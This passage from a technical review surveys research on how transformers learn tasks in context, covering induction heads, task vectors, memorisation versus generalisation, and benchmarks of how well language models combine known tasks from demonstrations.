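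The most natural example of graded recognition uses personas. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of statements from one of three personas, such as an agreeable person or someone interested in science. As the number of statements typical of psychopathy grew from 0 to 128, the weight on that persona rose from one third to 0.95. When they mixed statements from two personas, the weight followed the proportions almost linearly, so a prompt does produce a stable blend when its evidence is mixed.

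The bracket experiment shows where task vectors stop being a useful description. Each task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, like "(())()" but longer, and there are 16,796 such strings. Each sequence contains the brackets of one string, in order, scattered among random digits. The next bracket can depend on one that opened much earlier.

The transformer learned to predict these sequences almost optimally, but its internal vectors had no fixed position for each task. At the points that required long-range matching, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the vectors. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% of it unexplained in the final layer, while the complete sequence of brackets so far left only about 3%. The model was tracking its place in the string, so averaging the vectors over positions would have mixed different states.

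The results largely held for Markov chains that depend on up to ten previous symbols, once the researchers accounted for all of those symbols, so long memory alone was not the problem. The bracket strings have no fixed limit on how many previous symbols matter, and the same may be true of many ordinary tasks, such as continuing a computer program.

### Generalisation before memorisation

If recognising the training tasks minimises the training loss, it is odd that models learn to do anything else. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers the explanation that models find the general solution before they memorise the training tasks.

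Turnbull and Simon used the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues, but replaced the transformer with kernel regression. This method predicts from the similarity between a new prompt and the training prompts, using a fixed measure of similarity. It can't develop new internal features, which makes its learning much easier to analyse. With more training prompts, it picks up increasingly complicated parts of the memorising solution:

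1. It first applies the average of the training tasks to every query.
2. It then learns terms that multiply an answer, its input and the query. Together these approximate regression on the demonstrations, and the model can do new tasks.
3. Finally, it learns more complicated terms that pull its estimate towards individual training tasks, and the error on new tasks rises again.

If the training tasks average to zero, the prediction in the second stage is approximately

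(d / (L + d + 1)) × the sum of y_i (x_i · x_query)

for L demonstrations in d dimensions. On average, this recovers a share L/(L + d + 1) of the true task vector. With seven demonstrations in five dimensions, that is only 54%, but with 96 demonstrations in three dimensions it is 96%. Nothing in the formula identifies a particular training task, so it works equally well for new ones.

The later terms depend on finer details of the training set, such as whether the task vectors are lopsided or have unusually many extreme values. A bell-shaped distribution is fully described by its average and spread, and a large random sample comes close to one, which is why more tasks help in this theory. But a well-chosen small set can also work. Turnbull and Simon trained a simple network with fixed random features on only four tasks in three dimensions, balanced so that they averaged to zero and varied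 equally in every direction. The network solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion training prompts.

They also tested transformers, which do develop their own features. Each model trained on a set of 256 tasks, and the sets differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. The model trained on ordinary random tasks was the first to memorise its tasks. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorisation, and removing it prevented memorisation throughout the run. This is good evidence that the number of tasks does not fully explain memorisation, although all these experiments concern linear regression.

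Cagnetta and Christensen found the same order with dice. Their transformer first approached the counting rule, then became better on the training dice and worse on new ones. With 512 dice of 32 faces each, recognition requires learning nearly 16,000 probabilities, while the counting rule belongs to a family of formulas with only about 1,000 adjustable numbers. Adding dice increases the number of probabilities to learn but doesn't enlarge the formulas, so the transformer stays close to the counting rule for longer. The number of tasks has a similar effect in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), where the error on test prompts rises during training with ten tasks but falls steadily with 100.

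Yan and colleagues' models seem to develop in the opposite order, since even those that eventually learned new tasks looked more like they were recognising known ones early in training. But three tasks made up 90% of the data, and a model can memorise three tasks quickly. Longer training favoured recognition there too. When the researchers extended the Markov runs from 30,000 to 100,000 steps, the models needed more than twice as many minor tasks to switch from recognition to learning.

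## Combining rules across attention layers

Some tasks are easier to describe as a series of steps than as a sum. To continue "fox tin, owl jar, fox", a model has to find the earlier "fox" and then copy the word after it. A fixed task direction can't supply "tin", because "fox" and "tin" are connected only in this prompt. A transformer can split the steps between layers, with one layer writing an intermediate result into the residual stream for a later layer to use. If each step follows a general rule, the combination might also work on material that wasn't in the training data.

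### How an induction head copies a pattern

The best-known example is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of attention heads in different layers that together continue A B … A with B:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends to the position just before each token and copies information from it. The vector at B now also contains a mark that means "preceded by A".
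2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the last token, A, with these marks and finds the match at B.
3. The induction head copies B to the last position, which makes B more probable as the next token.

A single layer could find the earlier A, but copying from that position would produce A again. It can't find B directly, because B's vector doesn't yet contain information about A.

Two matrices determine whether the marks are usable. The earlier head writes what it copies through a matrix W_OV, and the later head scores pairs of positions with a matrix W_QK, which combines its query and key matrices. If the last token has vector x and some position has a predecessor with vector p, that position's score is

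x · (W_QK W_OV p)

Suppose the product W_QK W_OV is λ times the identity matrix. Then the score is λ(x · p). If token vectors are orthogonal and have length one, the score is λ for a match and zero otherwise. With λ = 8 and one match among 64 positions, the matching position receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 63), or about 98% of the attention.

The identity matrix contains no information about which tokens go together, so the head can complete "fox tin" even if those words never appeared side by side in training. By contrast, a lookup table for a vocabulary of 64 tokens would need 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair. But the rule depends on the tokens' vectors. If the product preserves only some directions, the head can't distinguish tokens that differ only in the others, much as one-layer attention fails on features outside its learned directions.

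Bu and colleagues' transformer needs only one layer because its input already stacks each word on its label, a pairing that a previous-token head would otherwise make.

### A sudden change in training

In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks to copy. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, including a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice. They measured how well the model predicted the second copy. Some tokens were much more common than others in training. In the out-of-distribution test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated segments had 25 tokens.

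These changes affect only the inputs and their length, so copying remains a known task. The model still cannot succeed by memorising segments, since there are more than 10¹⁸ possible segments of just ten tokens.

At first the model learned only which tokens were common, and predicted the most common one regardless of the sequence. This reduced its error on sequences like those in training but not on the shifted test sequences. Around step 2,000, the error dropped sharply on both kinds of sequences. A one-layer model was still in the first phase after 20,000 steps, and its predicted probabilities almost exactly matched the overall token frequencies in the training data.

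The two-layer model's weights changed at the same time as its error. The first layer began attending to the previous token, even in completely random sequences, and the second began attending to the token it had to copy. The product W_QK W_OV developed a strong diagonal, as expected if it is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

Song and colleagues also compared the ten main directions that the first layer writes to with the ten main directions that the second layer reads from. They measured the largest cosine between the two subspaces, which rose abruptly. Even two random ten-dimensional subspaces of the model's 64-dimensional space would typically score about 0.7 on this measure. An average over all ten directions, which would be about 0.4 by chance, showed a similar pattern.

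*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports the same timing in a related task. At step 120 none of the heads had a clear role, but by step 200, when the loss had dropped, the first layer contained previous-token heads and the second contained induction heads.

Models also needed varied training data to learn the rule. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool, models failed to generalise within 20,000 steps if the pool had fewer than about 740 segments. With small pools, they memorised the segments instead. As in the regression experiments on task diversity, too little variety seems to make memorisation the easier way to reduce training error.

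### A shared subspace between layers

Pretrained models have many more heads to coordinate. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 144, and its previous-token and induction heads are spread over several layers. Song and colleagues propose that these heads communicate through a common low-dimensional subspace V, which they call the common bridge representation hypothesis. In the ideal case,

V = span(W_OV) = span(W_QKᵀ)

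for every relevant earlier and later head. The first span contains everything that an earlier head can write, and the second contains everything in its marks to which a later head can respond. If they are equal, a later head can use the output of any of the earlier ones, and heads of the same kind should be roughly interchangeable.

To test this, Song and colleagues selected an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model and shuffled the W_QK matrices among the induction heads. The probability of copying the correct token fell only slightly, but it fell much further when they inserted W_QK matrices from other heads. Shuffling W_OV among the previous-token heads gave the same pattern. But they had chosen these heads partly because their matrices matched well in pairs, so the result may not apply to every head that attends in the right way.

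In a second test, they estimated V from the induction heads' W_QK matrices, using 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and about 5% of the dimensions in larger models. They then edited the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores. Copying accuracy fell greatly when these heads could not read V, but only mildly when they could read nothing else. The second result is more informative, because removing the main directions that induction heads read is almost bound to damage them, whereas it is surprising that they still work without the other roughly 95%. Unlike the subspace patching used to study task vectors, this edit changes what attention can read from the residual stream without changing the stream's contents.

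The results were similar for three other tasks, including classifying objects from demonstrations. Song and colleagues don't explain how V forms during training, and they acknowledge that models may have other ways of composing operations.

### Removing induction heads from pretrained models

Unfamiliar labels make pretrained models more dependent on induction heads. Song and colleagues gave models prompts such as "baseball is sport, celery is plant, sheep is animal, lettuce is", then replaced the three categories with arbitrary symbols such as "$#". In a talk on this work, *Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?*, Zhong (2025) reports that six models classified every normal prompt correctly. With symbols, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 90%, compared with 33% for guessing.

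The researchers then removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores. This made little difference on normal prompts, but on symbolic ones it reduced accuracy significantly more than removing 50 random heads. They suggest that a model can answer the normal prompts from memorised facts, such as that lettuce is a plant. On symbolic prompts, it has to work out from the prompt which symbol stands for plants.

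The researchers also tested models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with ten worked solutions in each prompt. A second version replaced the names and objects with symbols. It was easier overall because they built it from 12 problems that a small model could already solve.

| | All heads | Without 250 induction heads | Without 250 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, normal problems | 59% | 1% | 50% |
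| Llama2-70B, symbols | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama3-70B, normal problems | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama3-70B, symbols | 96% | 51% | 94% |

Performance on the normal problems also dropped sharply here, so a task can depend on induction heads without being new. A worked solution has to reuse its intermediate results, and Song and colleagues suggest that this requires copying whether or not the names are familiar.

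Larger models may have additional routes to an answer. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, but a 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and feed-forward networks.

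### Showing the subtasks first

Copying always uses the same rule. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, studied whether a transformer can infer two rules from its prompt and chain them. The combined task, a modular double exponential, is

y = b^(a^x) mod 59

where "mod 59" means the remainder after division by 59. The numbers a and b define the task, and x is the input. For a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the inner step gives 2³ = 8, and 6⁸ leaves a remainder of 4.

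The researchers trained eight-layer transformers on 80% of the possible pairs of a and b and tested them on the rest. Every a and every b occurred in training, so the test pairs are recombined tasks. They are also new functions by Pruthi and colleagues' standard, because no two pairs compute the same function. The answer is b for x = 0 and b^a mod 59 for x = 1. These two answers determine a and b because both numbers are primitive roots, whose powers produce every remainder from 1 to 58.

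Each prompt contained 24 examples. In a "10-10-4" curriculum, ten showed a^x, ten showed b^x, and the last four showed the combined task. The "vanilla" models used for comparison trained on prompts with 24 examples of the combined task, and on the subtasks only in separate prompts. Both kinds of model therefore trained on the same tasks with the same weighting, and differed mainly in whether the subtasks and the combined task appeared in the same prompt.

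With a curriculum, the models could do the combined task zero-shot, before the prompt had shown any example of it. A vanilla model can only guess on its first question, so it is fairer to compare them with a vanilla model on its last few questions, after many demonstrations. The curriculum models still made fewer errors. They also did better with 37 in place of 59. With 41, only the curriculum with 11 examples of each subtask helped, because the models needed that many to learn the subtasks.

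The researchers trained linear classifiers to read intermediate values from the models' hidden vectors. During the combined task, the classifiers could recover both b and the exponent from the curriculum models, most accurately in layers 5 and 6. They were much less successful on the vanilla models.

The powers of b repeat every 58 steps, so the combined task uses the exponent a^x modulo 58, while the first subtask computes a^x modulo 59. For a = 2 and x = 6, the combined task needs 64 mod 58 = 6, but the subtask's answer is 64 mod 59 = 5. A model that chains the two steps therefore has to use what it has inferred about a in a new calculation instead of passing on the subtask's answer.

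In another test, the subtask examples used one pair of numbers and the combined task used a different pair. Models trained on 10-10-4 or 8-8-8 prompts failed, even with demonstrations of the combined task. A model trained on 4-4-16 prompts improved slightly with demonstrations. The classifiers could read its intermediate values well at the first combined question but much less well at later ones. The model seems to have composed the subtasks when it had no demonstrations of the combined task, then relied more on those demonstrations once they were available.

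Lee, Lampinen and colleagues describe their evidence about the mechanism as correlational, because a classifier may find a value that the model never uses. The mismatched prompts are stronger evidence that the answers depend on the subtask examples, but they don't show which layers combine those examples.

### Two routes to the same answer

A model could complete "China Beijing, France Paris, China" by adding a "capital" direction to "China" or by copying the word that followed "China" earlier. Removing part of the model should have different effects depending on which mechanism the model uses.

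| Removed | Adding a "capital" direction | Copying with an induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads in an earlier layer | Beijing | Fails |
| Bridge subspace, from what attention reads | Beijing | Fails |
| "Capital" direction | Fails | Beijing |

The first column assumes the model works as in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, where "Paris" itself contains the capital direction, so attention doesn't need to know which word came before it. A model that can both copy and add could still answer "Beijing" after losing either mechanism. To separate them, one can replace "Beijing" with a nonsense word, which leaves only copying, or drop the first pair, which leaves only addition.

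In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison between token induction heads, which copy the next token, and concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. With its token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and produce synonyms and antonyms. Disabling the concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, as expected if either route is enough. Without 32 of its token heads, it paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. These findings support the comparison only in part, because the results for token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models, and carrying a word's meaning is not the same as adding a task direction.

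Removing the heads that carry task vectors is a more direct test. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Removing the task-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy somewhat, but many of those heads also helped carry task vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the strongest task-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

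Song and colleagues did not spare such heads, so some of the performance loss they attribute to induction may come from lost task vectors. The two studies are still compatible, because Yin and Steinhardt mostly tested familiar relations, and Song and colleagues also found that induction heads mattered little when the labels were familiar.

### Combining the two

The symbolic classification task probably requires both mechanisms. "Lettuce" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so a head that matches only identical words has no match for it. A head could match it to "celery" by comparing only the part of the vector that represents plants, as attention does in Bu and colleagues' model. But the symbol to copy comes after "celery", so an earlier layer must first have added information about "celery" to the symbol's position. Zhong speculates that hidden states contain subspaces for rules as well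 as for concepts.

Induction heads may also produce task vectors. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, found that adding the output of induction heads to runs without demonstrations greatly improved classification. In Llama2-70B, accuracy with demonstrations was 81%. It fell to 33% without the top tenth of previous-token heads and to 2.5% without the top tenth of induction heads, but stayed at 79% when they removed random heads instead. The previous-token heads mainly helped to separate queries with different answers, while the induction heads moved the queries towards the correct labels. These experiments did not exclude task-vector heads from removal either, which may be why accuracy fell so much more than in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments.

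Individual heads also seem to change roles during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that in the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and task-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the task-vector heads had started as induction heads, so learning to copy may be a step toward learning to represent tasks.

The clearest case of both mechanisms working together is an arithmetic task in which models must add two numbers and then add one to the result. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models examples such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5" followed by "3+3=", where the correct continuation is 7. Both steps are familiar, but the combination is probably rare or absent in training. All six models tested could do the task to some extent. They could not simply copy the correct answer, because it never appeared among the demonstrations.

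The researchers replaced activations along particular paths in Gemma-2 9B to trace how it computes the extra step. On their account, early layers calculate the ordinary sum, so the model predicts 2 at "1+1=". Previous-token heads then record the discrepancy at the position of the 3. Later heads, which they call function induction heads, attend to such positions from the final equals sign and write "add one" into the residual stream.

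When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six function induction heads with the output those heads produced on a prompt of correct sums, accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. They also added the output of these heads and three weaker ones to a run on prompts like "2=2, 3=", which moved the prediction towards 4. So the heads find the rule by composition across layers, and their outputs add together to apply it. Each head contributes a different part of the effect, such as promoting the next number or suppressing the original one.

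The same heads contribute to shifting letters along the alphabet and to base-8 addition, where 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41. The decimal sum needs a correction only when the last digits add up to eight or more. The model made the full correction in only about 15% of those cases, and it changed 7% of the answers that needed no correction. It could infer a fixed shift from the demonstrations, but mostly failed to infer when to apply it.

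## How language models perform on combinations of known tasks

In the add-one experiment, every demonstration showed the combined task. It is harder to infer a combination from demonstrations that show each task separately. The most direct tests of this used models released between 2023 and early 2025, so the failure rates don't describe the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Two tasks shown separately

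Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, gave GPT-4 demonstrations of two simple tasks: capitalising a word marked with an asterisk, and swapping two words in parentheses. GPT-4 did each task correctly. When a query had both an asterisk and parentheses, GPT-4 failed to give the correct answer, "SPORTS PIE", and Claude 3 failed in the same way.

Xu and colleagues also tested open models systematically, with ten demonstrations per prompt. The demonstrations could include "* apple" with the answer "APPLE" and "( farm frog )" with the answer "frog farm". The model should then answer the query "( * bell * ford )", which combines both tasks, with "FORD BELL". Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, scored 100% on each task alone but only 37% on the combination.

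The same model scored 100% when the demonstrations showed the combination itself. It could therefore compute the combined function, but it often failed to identify the combination as the task from separate demonstrations.

### Separable and sequential combinations

Some combinations were much easier than this one. In a separable combination, each operation applies to a different part of the input. For example, a model that has seen numbers increase by one and words turn into capitals should change "684 cat" to "685 CAT". In a sequential combination, one operation applies to the result of the other. The correct answer to the query "* ( thirty-seven @ sixteen )" is the sum in capitals, "FIFTY-THREE".

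The table gives the accuracy of the Llama 2 models. The first two rows are separable combinations and the others are sequential. In the last column, the demonstrations showed the combination itself.

| Combination | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, combination shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word, add one to a number | 74% | 69% | 97% | 100% |
| Put a verb in the past tense, add one to a number | 32% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
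| Capitalise and swap | 7% | 1% | 37% | 100% |
| Add two numbers and capitalise | 3% | 23% | 44% | 100% |
| Swap and put in the past tense | 0% | 1% | 62% | 98% |
| Swap and give opposites | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Take a remainder, add two numbers plus one | 0% | 1% | 1% | 12% |

The last two rows provide little evidence about combining tasks, because Llama 2 70B had not mastered the separate tasks. It took remainders correctly only 43% of the time and gave the expected opposite 65% of the time.

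The scoring also favours separable combinations. Xu and colleagues divide the number of words that match the correct answer, position by position, by the answer's length. A model that changed "684 cat" to "685 cat" would score 50% for getting one of two words right. A model that changed "( * bell * ford )" to "BELL FORD" would also have completed half the task, but it would score zero because neither word would be in the right place. Half-finished answers can't produce a score of 97%, so the difference between the two kinds of combination is real, but it is probably smaller than the table suggests.

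Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on separable combinations but generally not on multi-step ones. Their figures don't fully support the second conclusion. On capitalising and swapping, Llama 3 scored 52% with 8 billion parameters and 72% with 70 billion. The original Llama models showed no such trend on swapping with the past tense, scoring 57%, 34%, 46% and 5% in order of size. Scale seems to help with multi-step combinations in some model families, but not reliably.

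The models also did fairly well on two tasks that translate English sentences into a formal language. One of these combines turning a passive sentence into an active one with making its object the subject. Larger models made fewer errors, especially in Llama 2. Xu and colleagues classify these combinations as separable too, because the changes affect different parts or aspects of the sentence.

### An explanation from linear attention

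To explain the difference, Xu and colleagues analyse one layer of linear attention. Each input is a vector x, and each label is a vector y with one entry per task. A demonstration of a single task fills in only that task's entry. The central assumption is that each task depends on its own set of coordinates of x, and that inputs for one task are close to zero in the other tasks' coordinates.

Suppose that the first coordinates describe words and the rest describe numbers. If the training inputs varied equally in every direction, the layer's prediction for task k would be proportional to

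the sum of y_i^(k) (x_i · x_query)

over all demonstrations i, where y_i^(k) is entry k of the label. Only word demonstrations contribute to the word entry, and their inner products with the query depend only on the query's word coordinates. The number entry works the same way. A query with both parts therefore gets both answers, without interference.

The theorem defines accuracy as the share of label entries with the correct sign. Accuracy with both kinds of demonstrations is at least the sum of the accuracies with each kind alone. For example, each kind might give half of the answer, and together they would give all of it. A corollary shows that if the tasks' inputs overlap, there is a case where having both kinds of demonstrations is no better than having one.

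The theory explains success on separable combinations better than failure on sequential ones. It always represents a combined answer as two labels side by side, so it cannot represent one operation acting on the result of the other, such as writing a sum in capitals. The corollary shows that overlap can cause failure, but it does not show that overlap caused the failures in the experiments.

The assumption of separate coordinates resembles the orthogonal concept parts in Bu and colleagues' theory, but the separable results don't test that theory well. In "684 cat", the number and the word are different tokens, so a transformer could handle each at its own position even if no token vector were a sum of parts. A better test would change two properties of a single word, for example by turning "pay" into "PAID".

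### When more demonstrations make things worse

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (October 2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues extended these experiments to 12 open models and nine combinations, including past tense with capitals. The newest models were Llama 3.3 70B and two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers didn't test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.

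Their prompts contained k demonstrations of each simple task and a few of the combination, in random order. One combination used an asterisk for opposites and a hash sign for swapping:

| Kind of demonstration | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Swap | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Combination | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |

For the query "* Rich Humble #", the correct answer is "Proud Poor". More demonstrations of the combination raised accuracy on such queries, but more demonstrations of the simple tasks, surprisingly, usually lowered it. When k rose from 2 to 30, for example, the average accuracy of the original Llama 13B fell by 7.5%. Extra demonstrations of the combination also lowered accuracy on queries for a simple task.

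The most informative errors were answers that applied only one of the two operations. As Liu and colleagues added demonstrations of opposites, the models more often gave opposites without swapping them. This resembles recognition in the dice experiments, where a model weights the complete tasks it knows by the evidence for each. A model that treated opposites, swapping and their combination as three unrelated tasks would make this mistake.

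The models seemed to match a query to demonstrations mostly by its symbols. Liu and colleagues replaced the asterisk and hash sign with parentheses in the query and the demonstrations of the combination. Adding simple demonstrations then made little difference. When they kept the symbols but changed what the combination did to the words, simple demonstrations still affected accuracy. Induction heads could match repeated symbols, although Liu and colleagues didn't identify the heads involved in these experiments.

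Bu and colleagues' theory makes no prediction for these prompts, because it requires all the words in a prompt to share one task concept. The group's 2025 follow-up allows several task concepts, and its transformer averages their task directions. But the average of "opposite" and "swap" does not represent doing one after the other. The results are therefore evidence of the theory's limited scope more than evidence against it.

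### Labelling the steps

Showing the intermediate result, as in chain-of-thought prompting, didn't remove the harm from simple demonstrations. With this change, a demonstration goes from "* Rich Humble #" to "Poor Proud #" and finally to "Proud Poor", but models could still apply the wrong operation at a step. For "* Grow Respect #", a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" but then answered "Respect Grow". It should only have swapped the words, but it also reversed their meanings again.

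Liu and colleagues' own remedy, expanded chain-of-thought, rewrites every demonstration in the same numbered format and marks missing steps with question marks:

| Kind of demonstration | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | * Rich Humble # | Poor Proud # | Proud Poor |
| Opposites | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand | ??? |
| Swap | ??? | Sad Less # | Less Sad |

The format gives the order of the tasks, with opposites first and swapping second. It gave the best average accuracy for 10 of the 12 models. The following figures are for prompts with 30 demonstrations of each simple task and two of the combination.

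| Model | Answers only | Intermediate result shown | Numbered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 70B | 71.3% | 85.9% | 88.7% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the newest models, the intermediate results alone were enough.

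Liu and colleagues motivate the method with a bound on how many examples a learner needs. Suppose there are ten possible operations, any two of which give different results on at least 10% of inputs, and the learner may fail 5% of the time. If the learner knows which step each example belongs to, and the examples of the combination show their intermediate results, about 60 examples per step are enough to identify a two-step combination. If it sees only inputs and final answers, the corresponding bound is about 76 examples to bring the error below 10%. The difference is small for two steps, but for ten steps the bounds are about 76 examples per step with intermediate results and 260 examples without them. A separate result shows that any learner that can't tell the kinds of examples apart must sometimes make large errors.

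The method improves performance by telling the model how the task divides into steps and which demonstrations belong to which step, so whoever writes the prompt must already know both. The gains support Liu and colleagues' diagnosis that models misalign the demonstrations, but they don't show that models can discover a combination on their own.

### Three rules on a grid

*Compositional-ARC* (2025) tests a similar ability with pictures. A shape on a ten-by-ten grid can move, rotate, reflect, grow or change colour. Each prompt has its own rules, which depend on the object's shape, its colour and whether a particular second object is present. For example, L-shaped objects might move down while green objects reflect.

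The 12 demonstrations show each rule alone and each pair of rules, and the query requires all three at once. As a control, the researchers also gave models three demonstrations of the full combination.

| Model | Single rules and pairs shown | Full combination shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1.0% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 2.7% | 30.1% |
| o3-mini, low effort (2025) | 0.5% | 64.0% |
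| Small transformer trained for the test | 78.3% | 99.9% |

The o3-mini model, which writes out long reasoning, was the best of the three general models when the prompt showed the combination but the worst when it had to build the combination from its parts. In more than 30% of its errors, it applied only one of the three rules, which is similar to the errors Liu and colleagues found. The test used the low reasoning setting, so the result may understate what o3-mini could do.

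The small transformer has only 5.7 million parameters. It trained on many problems in which the rules kept changing, so it could not memorise what a colour or shape meant. Its training did not include the test combinations, such as moving, rotating and growing. It averaged 86.7% across four ways of dividing the data. This is strong evidence that the transformer architecture does not prevent models from combining rules they infer from demonstrations. The general models had apparently not learned to do this from ordinary training.

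The small model relied heavily on the pairs. Its average accuracy fell to 75.3% when the researchers removed the single rules from its demonstrations, and to 21.0% when they removed the pairs. Adding one rule to a familiar pair seems much easier than combining three rules from scratch. These results don't require the model to represent concepts in a particular way. A model could learn to combine rules through several layers of processing without any vector being a simple sum of parts.

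### Small models trained on letters

The worst results come from Zhao and colleagues' letter experiment, in which the prompt names the operations. The models always gave the full chain of steps correctly for sequences from training, but did so in only 0.01% of cases for new combinations of known operations. They were never correct when the prompt included one or two unknown operations.

Models trained on every two-step sequence except F1 F1 always got the first step right but almost always got the final answer wrong. They tended to continue as if the sequence were F1 F2, the most similar one in the training data. They also failed on strings of three or five letters after training on strings of four.

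Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so the results may not apply to large language models. They acknowledge that this artificial setting may not capture the richness of natural language. To partly address this concern, they used models with up to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the same kind of data, and they found similar trends.

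Fine-tuning doesn't fully answer the question, because the larger models learn from the same narrow set of sequences. Two operations allow only four two-step sequences, and three of them were in the training data. A model can fit those three without learning that each operation's name stands for an independent step. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models trained on many more sequences and could handle new ones of familiar length. Zhao and colleagues' near-zero score is therefore better evidence about training with too little variety than about transformers in general.

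In their follow-up, the models quickly learned to handle the missing kind of sequence when it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, which also makes the failure look less fundamental.

### Knowing both steps but not the combination

A model can also fail when the demonstrations show the full combination. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used two-step tasks such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish, which turns "bogus" into "auténtico". Each prompt contained ten demonstrations of the complete task. They counted how often a model that could do both steps separately still got the combination wrong, and called this the compositionality gap.

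In Llama 3, a model family from 2024, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures come from four tasks with 100 examples each, and the reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o4-mini may differ from GPT-4o in other ways.

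Khandelwal and Pavlick also ran a test that bears directly on the theory of concept parts. For each task, they looked for a single vector that could be added to each input word's vector to reach the answer's vector. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the quality of this fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in how often the intermediate answer, such as the English antonym, was visible inside the model. A better fit meant it was visible less often. The fit accounted for only 10% of the variation in accuracy.

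The weak relation between how well a task fits simple addition and how well models perform it is evidence against the simple version of the theory. If addition made combinations possible, models should do better on tasks that fit it well. The result doesn't rule out task vectors, because they act on a word after several layers of processing, and this test compared fixed input vectors with fixed output vectors. The analysis also covered only the tasks on which the model had at least ten correct answers.

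### Models of 2026

The strongest current models learn complicated new rules from demonstrations. In the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, a few solved examples show the rule for the query. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists November 2026 scores of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These puzzles resemble the easier condition in *Compositional-ARC*, where the demonstrations show the full combination, rather than the harder one with separate rules.

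Current models have also solved open problems in mathematics, for which nobody could have demonstrated the answer. Language models can therefore combine more than GPT-4 and Llama 2 managed to. However, a model working on an open problem can reason at length and use everything it learned in training, so its success doesn't show how well it would infer a combination from ten short demonstrations.

Current models can still lose accuracy when a prompt contains several tasks. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) selected difficult science questions that Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly in all three attempts. Accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when one prompt contained ten of these questions.

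They attribute the loss to how models divide their reasoning between questions. Across the models and datasets they studied, models typically spent about k^−0.54 times the usual amount of reasoning on each of k questions, or about 29% for ten questions. This affects questions that need long reasoning most, since easy ones can be answered with less than the usual amount. Because the questions are unrelated and the model has no rule to infer, the result would be the same whether or not models represent words as sums of concepts.

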